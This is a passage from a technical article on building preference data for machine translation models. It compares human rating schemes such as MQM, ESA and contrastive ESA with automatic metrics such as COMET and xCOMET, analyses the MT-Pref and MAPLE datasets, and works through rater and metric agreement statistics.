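# Preference data for machine translation from expert ratings and automatic metrics

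## Why translation models are trained on preferences, and who supplies them

Many of the strongest machine translation systems are now large language models, which developers train in stages. One of the newer stages uses preference data, which consists of pairs of translations of the same text with the better one labeled. The labels can come from professional linguists, who charge by the hour, or from automatic quality metrics, which are programs that score a translation in moments. Two datasets from 2024, MT-Pref and the one built for the translation model ALMA-R, took all or nearly all of their labels from metrics.

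### One reference, many good translations

The older method is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a source text x and a reference translation y, meaning a human translation that serves as the model answer, and adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to y. The training minimises

−log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of y given x under the model. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, the paper behind MT-Pref, see two weaknesses here. A source text usually has many valid translations, some better than others, and a loss that works word by word does not measure whether the sentence as a whole is right. If the reference reads "The shop is closed", the loss penalises "The store is closed", and the penalty can be as large as for a real mistake. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts,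 Errors, and Context*, met the same difficulty in evaluation, where the set of correct answers is "large and usually unknown".

References also contain errors. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced ALMA-R, gives an example from FLORES-200, a widely used collection of human-translated sentences. According to the Chinese source, a man named Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. The English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which doesn't explain what a CEP is. ALMA-R's predecessor, ALMA-13B-LoRA, and OpenAI's GPT-4 both give the council's full name. A model that imitates this reference learns to omit information in the source.

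FLORES-200, however, consists of English sentences that translators rendered into other languages, so the English "reference" is the original and the Chinese "source" is the translation. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president in those years, and the English presumably means the fifth council formed under him. The mistake is in the Chinese translation, which the two models translated faithfully. The pair is still bad training data because its halves do not match.

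Xu and colleagues measured how often a model's translation scores above the reference, using two metrics that need no reference. They tested about 2,000 sentences per direction for five languages paired with English, and no person checked the scores. Into English, ALMA-13B-LoRA's output scored above the reference 73% of the time under one metric and 60% under the other. Out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. One would expect some gap between the directions if the references for translation into English are original English text.

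Human ratings are firmer evidence, and they no longer always favor human translations. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators reassess systems from 2020, every human translation was rated above every machine translation. But in the Japanese–Chinese results of *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), annotators gave the human reference 1.32 error points per segment and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 slightly fewer, 1.22. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for English–Japanese in *Contrastive ESA*. In their preferred set-up, a professional human translation averaged 81.3 out of 100, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.2 and a system named Algharb at 82.6. For these language pairs at least, a developer who trains a strong model to copy references is training it on translations that the best systems already match.

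### The preference triplet

Imitation has another gap, which is that the model gets only good examples. Strong models still make small slips, such as leaving out part of a sentence, and Xu and colleagues argue that SFT has no means of teaching a model to reject them. A preference triplet adds the missing half. It consists of a source text, a chosen translation and a rejected translation, as in this invented case:

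- Source (German): *Der Laden bleibt bis auf Weiteres geschlossen.*
- Chosen: *The shop will stay closed until further notice.*
- Rejected: *The shop will stay closed.*

The rejected sentence is good English, and its only error is that it omits "until further notice". Many of the triplets in ALMA-R's data similarly include a rejected translation that a reader might accept on its own. Training objectives such as DPO and CPO (direct and contrastive preference optimization) then increase the model's preference for the chosen translation over the rejected one.

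### How people rate translations

Most of the rating schemes relevant here developed around WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research teams submit systems and the organisers collect human ratings of the output.

In *direct assessment (DA)*, the simplest method, the annotator gives each translation one number for overall quality, usually from 0 to 100. This is quick and needs no special training, but the scores are noisy, so many are needed to tell two similar systems apart.

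*Scalar quality metric (SQM)* is also a human rating, despite the name, and uses a scale with descriptions attached to its points. In the version Freitag and colleagues used, 6 stands for perfect meaning and grammar, 4 for most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes, 2 for some of the meaning, and 0 for nonsense. In 2022 WMT merged the two schemes into DA+SQM, a continuous slider with SQM-style labels, which MT-Pref's linguists used.

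*Multidimensional quality metrics (MQM)*, another human rating scheme, replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. A trained annotator highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors, so lower is better. In the weighting used by Freitag and colleagues, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to annotate 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing between systems, so the weight is a useful convention rather than a measurement of how much worse a major error is.

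*Error span annotation (ESA)* keeps MQM's error highlighting but drops its error categories. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the translation from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested ESA against MQM on English–German output in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators typically needed 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage. MQM ranked the systems no better than ESA did, as both schemes ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as WMT's own, independently collected MQM ratings.

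A DA annotator might give the rejected translation about the shop a 70. Under MQM, the translation has one accuracy error, an omission, and loses 5 points if the annotator judges it major or 1 if minor. An ESA annotator would mark the omission before choosing a score, and might choose one lower than 70 after marking the error.

For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same source at once. In Zouhar and colleagues' test, professional translators took 53.7 seconds per segment when shown three translations at once, down from 77.8 when shown one at a time. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, which is still large given that the eight best entries lay within about 7 points of each other. Some of this disagreement doesn't harm preference labels, because a strict annotator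 is strict about both translations in a pair and only their order matters. But when the same annotator scored the same translation twice, the two scores still differed by about 10 points, which general strictness cannot explain.

The choice of annotators also matters. For Chinese–English in 2020, WMT's crowd workers ranked one of the human translations last of the nine entries they rated, while professional translators using MQM ranked it second of ten. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics matched the professionals' ranking of systems better than the crowd workers did, so cheap human labels are not necessarily more reliable than automatic ones.

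### From ratings to metrics

The oldest metrics in common use are lexical metrics, which are not trained on human ratings. They measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. BLEU counts matching word sequences and penalises output that is too short, while chrF counts matching character sequences. A good translation therefore scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

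A neural metric is a model trained on ratings like those above. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built an influential one. Their metric starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, which converts the source s, the translation h and the reference r each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the content of the text. The metric multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element, to bring out where the translation departs from the other two, and a small network turns the result into a single score f(s, h, r). Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of

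(f(s, h, r) − y)²,

where y is the score a human gave. A trained metric of this kind is a statistical prediction of what an annotator would have said.

Rei and colleagues also trained a version on comparisons. They took two translations of the same source, named the one with the higher DA score h⁺ and the other h⁻, and trained the model to place h⁺ closer than h⁻ to both the source and the reference. For the source, the loss is

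max{0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε},

where d is the distance between two vectors and ε is a margin; the term for the reference has the same form. The loss falls to zero once h⁻ is farther away than h⁺ by at least ε. This version beat the ones that predict scores in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. For English–German its correlation with human judgments was 0.43, against 0.25 for BLEU.

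Without the reference, the data for this second version consists of preference triplets whose labels all come from human ratings. However, it excludes pairs with similar scores, because WMT's rule at the time counted a pair only if its two DA scores differed by more than 25 points. Modern preference datasets often pair strong systems' translations, which an expert would rate much closer together than that.

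Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation from the source text alone, without a reference. CometKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET-22, a later COMET model, and both were trained on the same human ratings. In practice, preference data needs QE metrics because fresh text from the web comes with no reference. Where a reference exists, it may be one of the translations being compared, as in ALMA-R's data, and a metric that measures closeness to the reference cannot measure the quality of the reference itself.

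Metric labels are therefore indirect human judgments. When a neural metric scores translation A above translation B, no person has looked at either; the metric extrapolates from annotators' ratings of other translations, mostly by older systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 plus one further collection, and the newer MetricX-25 on ratings from 2015 to 2023. Metrics can also pick up the annotators' habits. For instance, Kocmi and colleagues note in their case for ESA that DA scores favour fluency over accuracy, and a metric trained on DA scores may well do the same. Some recent metrics skip the ratings and prompt a general-purpose language model for a score, which makes the link to human judgment harder to trace.

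### Experts are costly, metrics are cheap

We can roughly estimate the saving from MT-Pref, which has about 18,000 triplets, each picked from up to six translations. At 54 seconds per translation, experts would need up to 1,600 hours to rate all the translations, or about $32,000 at the $20 an hour that Agrawal and colleagues paid their linguists. The 54 seconds are for paragraphs, so single sentences should go faster. A company could afford that, but it would also have to find qualified linguists for every language pair and pay them again whenever better systems made the old translations obsolete.

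Many researchers avoid the expense of human ratings even for evaluation, which needs far fewer of them. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the main 2025 computational linguistics conferences and found no human evaluation in 55. In training, researchers often explicitly substitute automatic metrics for human judgments. For example, Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a QE model "as a proxy for human preferences".

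Metrics and experts may disagree, most easily when they compare two translations of the same source, which is the comparison that preference labels record. On WMT's 2025 measure of agreement with human annotators on such comparisons, chrF, which is not trained on ratings, scored 0.554, above the trained metrics COMET-22 (0.539) and CometKiwi (0.484). Trained metrics had ranked highest the year before. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may explain it. So it is an open question whether a metric's label can replace an expert's when both translations are good, and whether a model trained on such labels translates better according to people or only according to the metric.

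Translation is a good field for testing a proxy for human judgment because WMT has checked metrics against human ratings since 2008. The ratings are public, so anyone can measure how much a metric's scores differ from them. WMT (2026) lists them for metric developers, from the 2008 rankings to the 2025 ESA scores.

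## Collecting expert ratings and turning them into preferences

Before labeling MT-Pref with an automatic metric, Agrawal and colleagues ran a small study in which two linguists provided 2,000 ratings of translations from strong systems. They used the ratings to find the metric closest to expert judgment, then labeled the 18,000 triplets with it. They later used the ratings to test whether the trained models gave higher probability to the translations a linguist preferred, but did not use any of them as training labels.

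### The MT-Pref rating study

The source texts were drawn at random from WMT's 2023 test sets, 200 from English–German and 200 from Chinese–English. Five systems translated each one: Google Translate, GPT-4, ALMA-13B-R (the model from the ALMA-R paper) and two sizes of TowerInstruct, an open model specialised for translation. None of the five had been trained on these test sets.

One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a source together and scored each one, for a total of 1,000 ratings per language pair. The linguists could adjust their scores to express a preference between close translations, or give equal scores to translations of equal quality. The work took 10 to 11 hours per language pair, or 36 to 40 seconds per translation, and cost little more than $200 at $20 an hour.

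In their main text, Agrawal and colleagues describe a continuous scale from 0 to 100 with seven labeled tick marks, but their guidelines for the linguists give a scale from 0 to 6. Presumably both describe the same slider, with the ticks numbered 0 to 6, so a 4 would sit at about 67 points.

The table shows each system's mean score out of 100, and how many of the 200 sources it came first on, alone or tied.

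| System | English–German mean | Times first | Chinese–English mean | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.98 | 66 | 79.12 | 108 |
| Google Translate | 86.87 | 62 | 79.85 | 114 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.53 | 53 | 69.12 | 56 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 84.96 | 46 | 66.02 | 51 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 83.32 | 37 | 68.66 | 63 |

Agrawal and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems in English–German, but this doesn't show that they are equal. The study used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats two systems' scores as unrelated samples, although both systems translated the same sources. A test that compares the scores source by source would detect smaller differences.

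In Chinese–English, Google Translate and GPT-4 scored about ten points higher than the other three, a significant difference. The linguist also flagged up to 25% of the Chinese sources as problematic. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that open models handle noisy text less well, but they don't report mean scores without the flagged sources, which would test the idea.

About 10% of the English–German pairs and 25% of the Chinese–English pairs were ties. The "times first" columns add up to 264 and 392 for 200 sources each, so on average 1.3 translations shared first place in English–German and nearly 2 in Chinese–English. Choosing one of the five translations at random would thus pick one of the linguist's favorites 26% of the time in English–German and 39% in Chinese–English. These are the baselines for judging the metric behind MT-Pref's labels, which reaches 47% and 49% on the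 same task.

### From scores to pairs

Suppose a linguist scores five translations of one source, with A at 92, B and C at 90, D at 74 and E at 54. These translations form ten pairs, and the number of triplets depends on the rule for turning pairs into labels.

| Rule | Triplets from this source |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 (A over E) |
| Every pair with unequal scores | 9 |
| Gap of more than 5 points | 7 |
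| Gap of more than 25 points | 3 (A, B and C, each over E) |

MT-Pref uses the first rule but applies it to metric scores. The last rule is WMT's old rule for DA scores, which the early COMET work also followed.

B and C have the same score, and the simplest way to handle a tie is to drop the pair. But the tie carries information, because a linguist looked at both translations and found no reason to prefer one. Metric scores have many decimal places and almost never tie, so a metric would rank B and C however small the difference. Even if all five systems translated a source perfectly, pairing the best and worst metric scores would still produce a "rejected" translation. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Pref always forces an order, and they suggest that neutral pairs could help a model focus on quality rather than style.

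The 2-point gap between A and B is weak evidence of which is better. In the contrastive ESA test, when annotators scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by about 10 points. If such errors are normally distributed and independent for each translation, the error in the gap between two translations has a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. A translation that is truly 2 points better then gets the higher score only 56% of the time. This rises to 93% for a true gap of 18 points, like that between A and D, and to above 99% for 38 points. These percentages are probably too low for translations shown on the same screen, because a rater who misreads the source will misjudge both in the same direction. Requiring a minimum gap removes the least reliable labels, but it also removes close pairs, which are most of what strong systems produce.

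Raters use the scale differently. One who is equally strict about every translation doesn't change the gaps between scores, but a cautious one who uses only half the range shrinks them. If the cautious rater gives the five translations 92, 91, 91, 83 and 73, their order stays the same, but no gap exceeds 25 points, so the last rule produces no preferences.

Things get worse if different people rate the translations of one source. Should a strict rater get A and a lenient one D, the pair may come out backwards. Zouhar and Kocmi note a related risk in one of the assignment schemes of their rating tool, Pearmut: it hands out items at random, so a pessimistic annotator can see one system more often than the others. The safest remedy is to have the same person rate all the translations of a source, as in MT-Pref. Otherwise one can rescale each rater's scores before comparing them:

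z = (s − m) / d,

where s is a score, m is that rater's mean and d is the standard deviation of that rater's scores.

Rescaling can also erase real differences, for instance if one rater happened to receive better translations. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Rescaling raised α from 0.18 to 0.41 for grammaticality but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.51 for translation quality.

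### MAPLE: human scores as training labels

Another dataset, MAPLE, relies on human scores for all its training labels. Zhu, Trenous and colleagues built it to improve one model, VicunaMT (*A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*, 2024). They had made VicunaMT by fine-tuning a general chat model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 sentence pairs from older WMT test sets.

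MAPLE covers English–German and English–Chinese translation in both directions. Every source has five translations. In the training set, one is WMT's human reference and the other four come from VicunaMT itself, one by beam search (which looks for the model's most probable output) and three by random sampling. The rejected translations are thus mistakes the model is liable to make. The training set has 1,100 sources per direction, from the WMT tests of 2020 and 2021, and the development set has about 200 more per direction, for a total of 5,200 sources and 26,000 translations.

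Zhu and colleagues gave priority to sources on which VicunaMT's beam-search output had a COMET score between 75 and 85 and its four outputs varied widely in score. They did this because VicunaMT translates many WMT sentences without error, and five good translations are of little use for training it. An automatic metric therefore influenced this dataset too. A source was less likely to reach a human rater if COMET wrongly scored a flawed translation of it as excellent.

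Two professional translators then rated each source's five translations, all on one screen, in random order and without knowing where they came from. They moved a slider from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.2. A 3 means the main meaning is lost, and a 4 means the meaning generally survives but the wording is mechanical. A 5 conveys the full meaning without grammatical errors but doesn't sound like a native speaker, and a 6 is what a good professional would write. The final score is the average of the two translators' ratings. There are 52,000 ratings in total, which would take roughly 550 hours at the pace of MT-Pref's linguists.

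The references scored highest on average, but the beam-search output scored higher than the reference in 21% of cases. In one example, a German news item describes a meeting of car enthusiasts in Südstadt, a district of Nuremberg. The reference mistranslates the location as "a city south of Nürnberg", while VicunaMT's best translation gets it right.

Zhu and colleagues trained on the scores themselves, not only on the order. For two translations y₁ and y₂ with human scores r₁ > r₂, training raises the value of

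π(y₁ | x)^d / (π(y₁ | x)^d + π(y₂ | x)^d), with d = r₁ − r₂.

If d is close to zero, the fraction stays near one half almost whatever the model does, so a near-tie barely changes the model and an exact tie doesn't change it at all. A larger d gives the pair more weight. This handles small gaps without a threshold. With five translations, the method compares the best with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on. Zhu and colleagues also add an ordinary SFT term on the best translation.

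The table gives average COMET scores on the WMT 2022 test set for VicunaMT and Mistral-Instruct, which produced none of MAPLE's translations.

| Further training on MAPLE | VicunaMT | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 81.03 |
| SFT on the references | 82.07 | 81.79 |
| SFT on the best-rated translations | 82.06 | 81.62 |
| Preferences, order only | 82.22 | 81.92 |
| Preferences, order and score gaps | 83.00 | 82.56 |

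Most of preference training's advantage over SFT on the references came from the size of the gaps between ratings. With only the order of the translations, it was barely better than SFT. The usual triplet format keeps only the order, so it may lose most of this advantage, although other training objectives may make better use of the order than this one did. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by training on all five translations. When they used only two, the best and the worst worked better than the top two.

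Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on more imitation data, up to 1.4 million sentence pairs, but neither performed as well as it had with MAPLE's 4,400 training sources.

People also checked the outcome, which is useful because COMET had helped to select the sources. On the MAPLE scale, VicunaMT's translations after preference training scored 3.7% to 5.7% higher than before, depending on the direction, and 2.5% to 5.0% higher than those of the version trained on references. The margin of error was 1.7 percentage points. BLEU fell slightly in two of the four directions. The experiment shows that expert preferences can improve a translation model more than training on references does. However, Zhu and colleagues did not train a version on the same translations with metric scores in place of the human ones, so the experiment cannot show that the preferences needed to come from experts.

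### What a single rater leaves unknown

MAPLE averages the scores of two translators, while MT-Pref uses one linguist per language pair. If that linguist scores translation A above translation B, there is no way to tell whether A is better, whether the linguist personally prefers A's style, or whether the scores would be different the next day.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often one expert agrees with two others about which of two translations is better. Three professional linguists marked errors in two Russian translations of each of 300 English texts from WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests, and scored accuracy and fluency separately. One linguist agreed with the other two 75.3% of the time by error score, 67.3% by accuracy score and 70.0% by fluency score. The translations were chosen to be challenging, so easier pairs would bring more agreement.

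We can turn these figures into a rough error rate. Assume that one translation in each pair really is better and that each linguist independently identifies it with probability p. Two linguists then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement of 75.3% gives p ≈ 0.86, and agreement of 67% to 70% gives p ≈ 0.80. MT-Pref's linguists gave overall scores without marking errors, so 0.80 may be the better estimate. If so, a single expert would mislabel about one in five hard pairs, and even a perfect metric would match that expert only 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 90% of the time. The model is crude because it ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally hard, when some are obvious and others have no right answer.

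Results vary a lot more among studies that report correlations. For *MTQE.en-he* (2026), three experts rated Google Translate's Hebrew versions of 959 English segments from 0 to 100. Each expert's scores correlated at only 0.52 to 0.56 with the average of the other two. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), a benchmark of non-literal translation, reports correlations above 0.9 between its annotators. Correlations depend heavily on how much the translations differ in quality. If a set includes both excellent and terrible translations, raters' scores will correlate well even if the raters disagree on every pair that is close in quality. For preference data, the share of pairs on which raters agree is more informative.

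A second opinion helps less if both raters are in a hurry. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave 13 carefully selected translators as much time as they wanted to rate eight English–Russian translations of each segment, one of them human. The translators marked errors on a five-point severity scale and gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency, a scheme named RATE. They were much slower than WMT's own annotators, who had rated the same translations with ESA, and they found far more errors:

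| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors per translation |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house annotators, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Selected translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. WMT's overall scores did not statistically separate seven of the eight entries, whereas the translators' scores sorted the eight into seven distinct levels. Skill, time and rating scheme all differ between the first and last rows, so the study does not show how much each contributed. The two ESA groups, though, differed mainly in who the annotators were and how long they took. MT-Pref's linguists spent under 40 seconds per translation, about the same as WMT's annotators, although the linguists did not have to mark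 errors.

The separate scores also show differences that one overall score can hide. The human translation was the most fluent of the eight, with 87.1 points to 84.1 for the best machine system, Dubformer, but Dubformer was more accurate, with 83.7 to 80.8. Two competent raters could disagree about which translation is better because one cares more about style, and a preference label wouldn't show either rater's reason.

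The same researchers had two more in-house annotators rate every translation with ESA. The average of the three scores varied less than a single score, but it distinguished no more systems, and the system ranking moved only slightly closer to the translators' ranking.

### Rating translations side by side

In MT-Pref, MAPLE and RATE, raters see every translation of a source at once. WMT adopted a version of this in 2026 with contrastive ESA. The test by Zouhar and colleagues shows which parts of the change matter for preference data.

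Some of the improvement comes from changes unrelated to comparison. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues showed one translation at a time but rewrote the guidelines, added a tutorial and replaced the continuous slider with steps of 5 points. The average difference between two annotators fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The steps also create more ties in the preference labels. Rounded to the nearest 5, the invented scores above become 90, 90, 90, 75 and 55. A, B and C now tie, which leaves the same seven pairs as the 5-point threshold did.

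The main trial compared screens with one, two, three and four translations. Three was best for both speed and agreement between annotators. Going from three to four raised the time per segment from 53.7 to 59.3 seconds and the difference between annotators from 17 to 19 points. The six annotators said they could handle between two and four translations at once, fewer than the five in MT-Pref and MAPLE or the eight in RATE. Annotators' consistency with themselves did not improve steadily as translations were added. Their two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points with one translation per screen, 14.1 with two, 10.5 with three and 8.4 with four.

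When annotators rated three translations per screen, the scores of two translations on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, and those of two on different screens by 17.8. Annotators' standards probably drift from one screen to the next, so some of the larger gap probably reflects drift rather than quality. Building preference pairs from translations on the same screen avoids this problem.

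Zouhar and colleagues also checked for three biases that comparison could introduce. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to its neighbors made very little difference. A strong neighbor lowered a translation's score, but only by about half a point on average. *Beyond Prompts* also reports a benefit from comparison. Annotators without translation training matched the experts' choice in 68.0% of pairs when they saw the two translations side by side, and in 65.0% when they saw them one at a time.

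WMT described contrastive evaluation as one of its largest changes for 2026. It also planned to have people rate nearly all submitted systems, whereas in earlier years it had first used metrics to drop the weakest ones. To make this feasible, it chose dynamic sampling, which decides during the campaign which systems to rate next. Pearmut's version more often selects the systems leading so far. Ratings collected that way would contain more comparisons between strong systems. Those comparisons are the most needed in preference data, and raters agree on them least.

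The new ratings also serve as the WMT gold standard for automatic metrics in 2026, although developers had only older kinds of ratings to build on. Garland and Berger (2026), who describe their entry in *Pterodactyl*, had to predict which translations the annotators would consider free of errors. They had no large set of contrastive ratings to tune on, so they looked for a system whose results changed little if the cut-off moved. They wrote that the effect of the new scheme on the results was not yet known.

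## How well metrics recover expert preferences

Agrawal and colleagues chose the metric that would label MT-Pref by comparing their linguists' ratings with six QE metrics, three averages of two metrics each, and the reference-based COMET. They selected the average of two xCOMET models of different sizes. xCOMET is a neural metric that marks errors and gives a score. For slightly more than half of the sources, the translation this average ranked first was not one the linguist had rated best. Yet COMET ranked the five systems in nearly the same order as the linguists did.

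### Measures of agreement

Suppose a metric scores the five translations from the earlier example like this:

| Translation | Linguist | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0.90 |
| B | 90 | 0.94 |
| C | 90 | 0.86 |
| D | 74 | 0.88 |
| E | 54 | 0.82 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship. If hᵢ and mᵢ are the human and metric scores of translation i, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages, it is

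r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²).

The Pearson correlation between the linguist's scores and the metric's scores is 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. It is this high mostly because E scores well below the rest on both.

The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so the size of the gaps between scores no longer matters. Tied translations each get the average of their ranks. In the example, the Spearman correlation is 0.67.

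*Kendall's τ* looks at pairs. If the metric and the linguist order a pairs the same way and b pairs the opposite way, then

τ = (a − b) / (a + b).

The linguist gave unequal scores in nine of the ten pairs. The metric ranks seven of these pairs the same way and reverses two (A–B and C–D), so τ is 0.56. Other versions of the formula treat ties differently. *Pairwise accuracy* is the percentage of pairs ranked the same way, here seven out of nine, or 78%; random guessing would average 50%. To compare systems rather than single translations, the same calculations use pairs of systems and each system's average score.

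*Precision@1* looks only at the translation the metric ranks first. Here the metric ranks B first and the linguist prefers A, so this source counts as a miss. If the linguist had tied A and B for first place, the source would have counted as a hit, so ties make the test easier.

Agrawal and colleagues compute correlations separately for each source text. If they had pooled all the translations, a metric could have achieved a higher correlation by scoring translations of hard texts lower, which doesn't help anyone choose between two translations of the same text.

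### The comparison behind MT-Pref

| Metric | English–German Spearman | English–German Precision@1 | Chinese–English Spearman | Chinese–English Precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.272 | 47.0% | 0.336 | 42.9% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.238 | 43.9% | 0.346 | 46.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.300 | 41.9% | 0.410 | 44.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.312 | 44.4% | 0.410 | 44.0% |
| MetricX-23-L | 0.238 | 37.9% | 0.409 | 42.4% |
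| MetricX-23-XL | 0.245 | 39.4% | 0.410 | 45.5% |
| xCOMET-XL+XXL | 0.329 | 47.0% | 0.411 | 48.7% |
| CometKiwi-XL+XXL | 0.252 | 43.9% | 0.357 | 41.4% |
| xCOMET-XXL + CometKiwi-XXL | 0.271 | 45.5% | 0.382 | 46.6% |
| COMET (with reference) | 0.286 | 50.5% | 0.211 | 47.1% |

The xCOMET-XL+XXL ensemble has the best Spearman correlations, but not the best Precision@1 in English–German, where COMET reaches 50.5% and the ensemble ties with CometKiwi-XL at 47.0%. The Precision@1 result contradicts Agrawal and colleagues' statement that the ensemble is best on both measures "across the board" and outperforms even COMET. In Chinese–English, the ensemble's Spearman correlation is only 0.001 above those of three single metrics, and xCOMET-XL alone has a higher Pearson correlation (0.456 vs. 0.434) and Kendall's τ (0.342 vs. 0.336).

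The study is too small to separate metrics this close. With about 200 sources, a Precision@1 near 47% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The published percentages fit 198 English–German and 191 Chinese–English sources rather than 200 each. On that basis, COMET apparently picked a translation the linguist liked best for 100 of the English–German sources, and the ensemble did so for 93. That difference of seven would be statistically significant only if the two metrics were both right or both wrong on all but about a dozen sources. In Chinese–English, the best and worst of the ten metrics differ by 14 sources.

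The ensemble's figures are also slightly inflated, because Agrawal and colleagues picked the best of nine candidates on the same ratings they used to report its quality. The ensemble was still a sensible choice, since averaging two metrics can cancel some of their separate errors, but the ratings don't show that it labels translations better than the runners-up.

The metric had a Kendall's τ of 0.270 in English–German and 0.336 in Chinese–English, which means it ordered roughly 64% and 67% of pairs as the linguist did, although the treatment of ties could change these percentages by a few points. The linguists in *Beyond Prompts* agreed with each other on 67% to 75% of difficult pairs. The figures are only loosely comparable because the languages and texts differ, but some of the metric's apparent mistakes are surely errors by the linguist.

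### What simple rules would score

The counts of how often each system came first, which gave the random-pick baselines, also show what other simple rules would have scored.

| Rule for choosing | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random (our calculation) | 26% | 36–39% |
| Always pick GPT-4 (our calculation) | 32–33% | 52–54% |
| Always pick Google Translate (our calculation) | 30–31% | 55–57% |
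| Pick the ensemble's favorite | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Pick COMET's favorite | 50.5% | 47.1% |

The ranges reflect the missing sources. A correlation is undefined if all five human scores are equal, so the missing sources are probably those where the linguist gave all five translations the same score. Leaving them out makes the remaining task harder.

In English–German, the metrics clearly help identify the best translation. The five systems are close in quality and the best one varies from case to case, but the ensemble finds the best translation far more often than always choosing the same system would. In Chinese–English, choosing by system alone, without looking at the translations, works better than any of the ten metrics. Google Translate and GPT-4 were about ten points better than the other systems on average, and the metrics too often ranked a translation from a weaker system first.

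The ensemble's Spearman correlation is higher in Chinese–English than in English–German, but its first choices improve less on random choice. They close only 16% to 19% of the gap between random choice and a perfect score in Chinese–English, compared with 28% in English–German. Correlations can mislead in this way because a wide spread in quality raises them, as it also does for correlations between human raters.

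The result suggests that knowing which system wrote a translation can predict expert preferences better than a metric's score. But always picking Google Translate isn't a good way to build a dataset, because someone must first find out which system is best, and the rule can't detect the source texts on which that system fails.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from creating substitute reference translations for WMT's 2026 test. Seven models, prompted in various ways, produced up to 26 translations of each document, and an automatic selector picked one, relying mainly on the QE metric MetricX-24. In WMT's human evaluation, the selected translations matched the strongest systems where the selector had kept a frontier model's translation, but scored up to 17 points lower out of 100 where it had not.

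### Checking the finished labels

Precision@1 is stricter than preference data requires. In the invented example, the metric scores B highest, while the linguist scores A highest, so the source counts as a miss. But MT-Pref's rule would pair B with E, and the linguist scored B 36 points above E, so the label is still correct. A more direct test is to show people the finished pairs and ask which translation is better.

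*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares COMET scores with human judgments. The researchers were training models to translate sentences either alone or with the preceding text as context. A model produced four translations of each sentence, two in each condition, and two variants of COMET scored them against a human reference. The researchers kept a pair only if its scores differed by between 0.2 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. Annotators then scored 200 random English–Spanish pairs without knowing which translation COMET had scored higher.

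The annotators preferred the chosen translation in 112 pairs and the rejected one in 66, and they scored the two equally in 22. The chosen translations averaged 74.97 points and the rejected ones 72.79. Li and colleagues conclude that the labels generally agree with human judgment. In the pairs where the annotators had a preference, COMET agreed with them 63% of the time (with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points), which is clearly better than chance, but it disagreed with them in more than a third of these pairs.

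Some of those disagreements are the annotators' own errors. The agreement between linguists in *Beyond Prompts* implied that a single expert judges about 80% of hard pairs correctly. If that also holds here, and the annotators' errors are unrelated to the metric's, then the share q of labels that are really correct satisfies

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.63,

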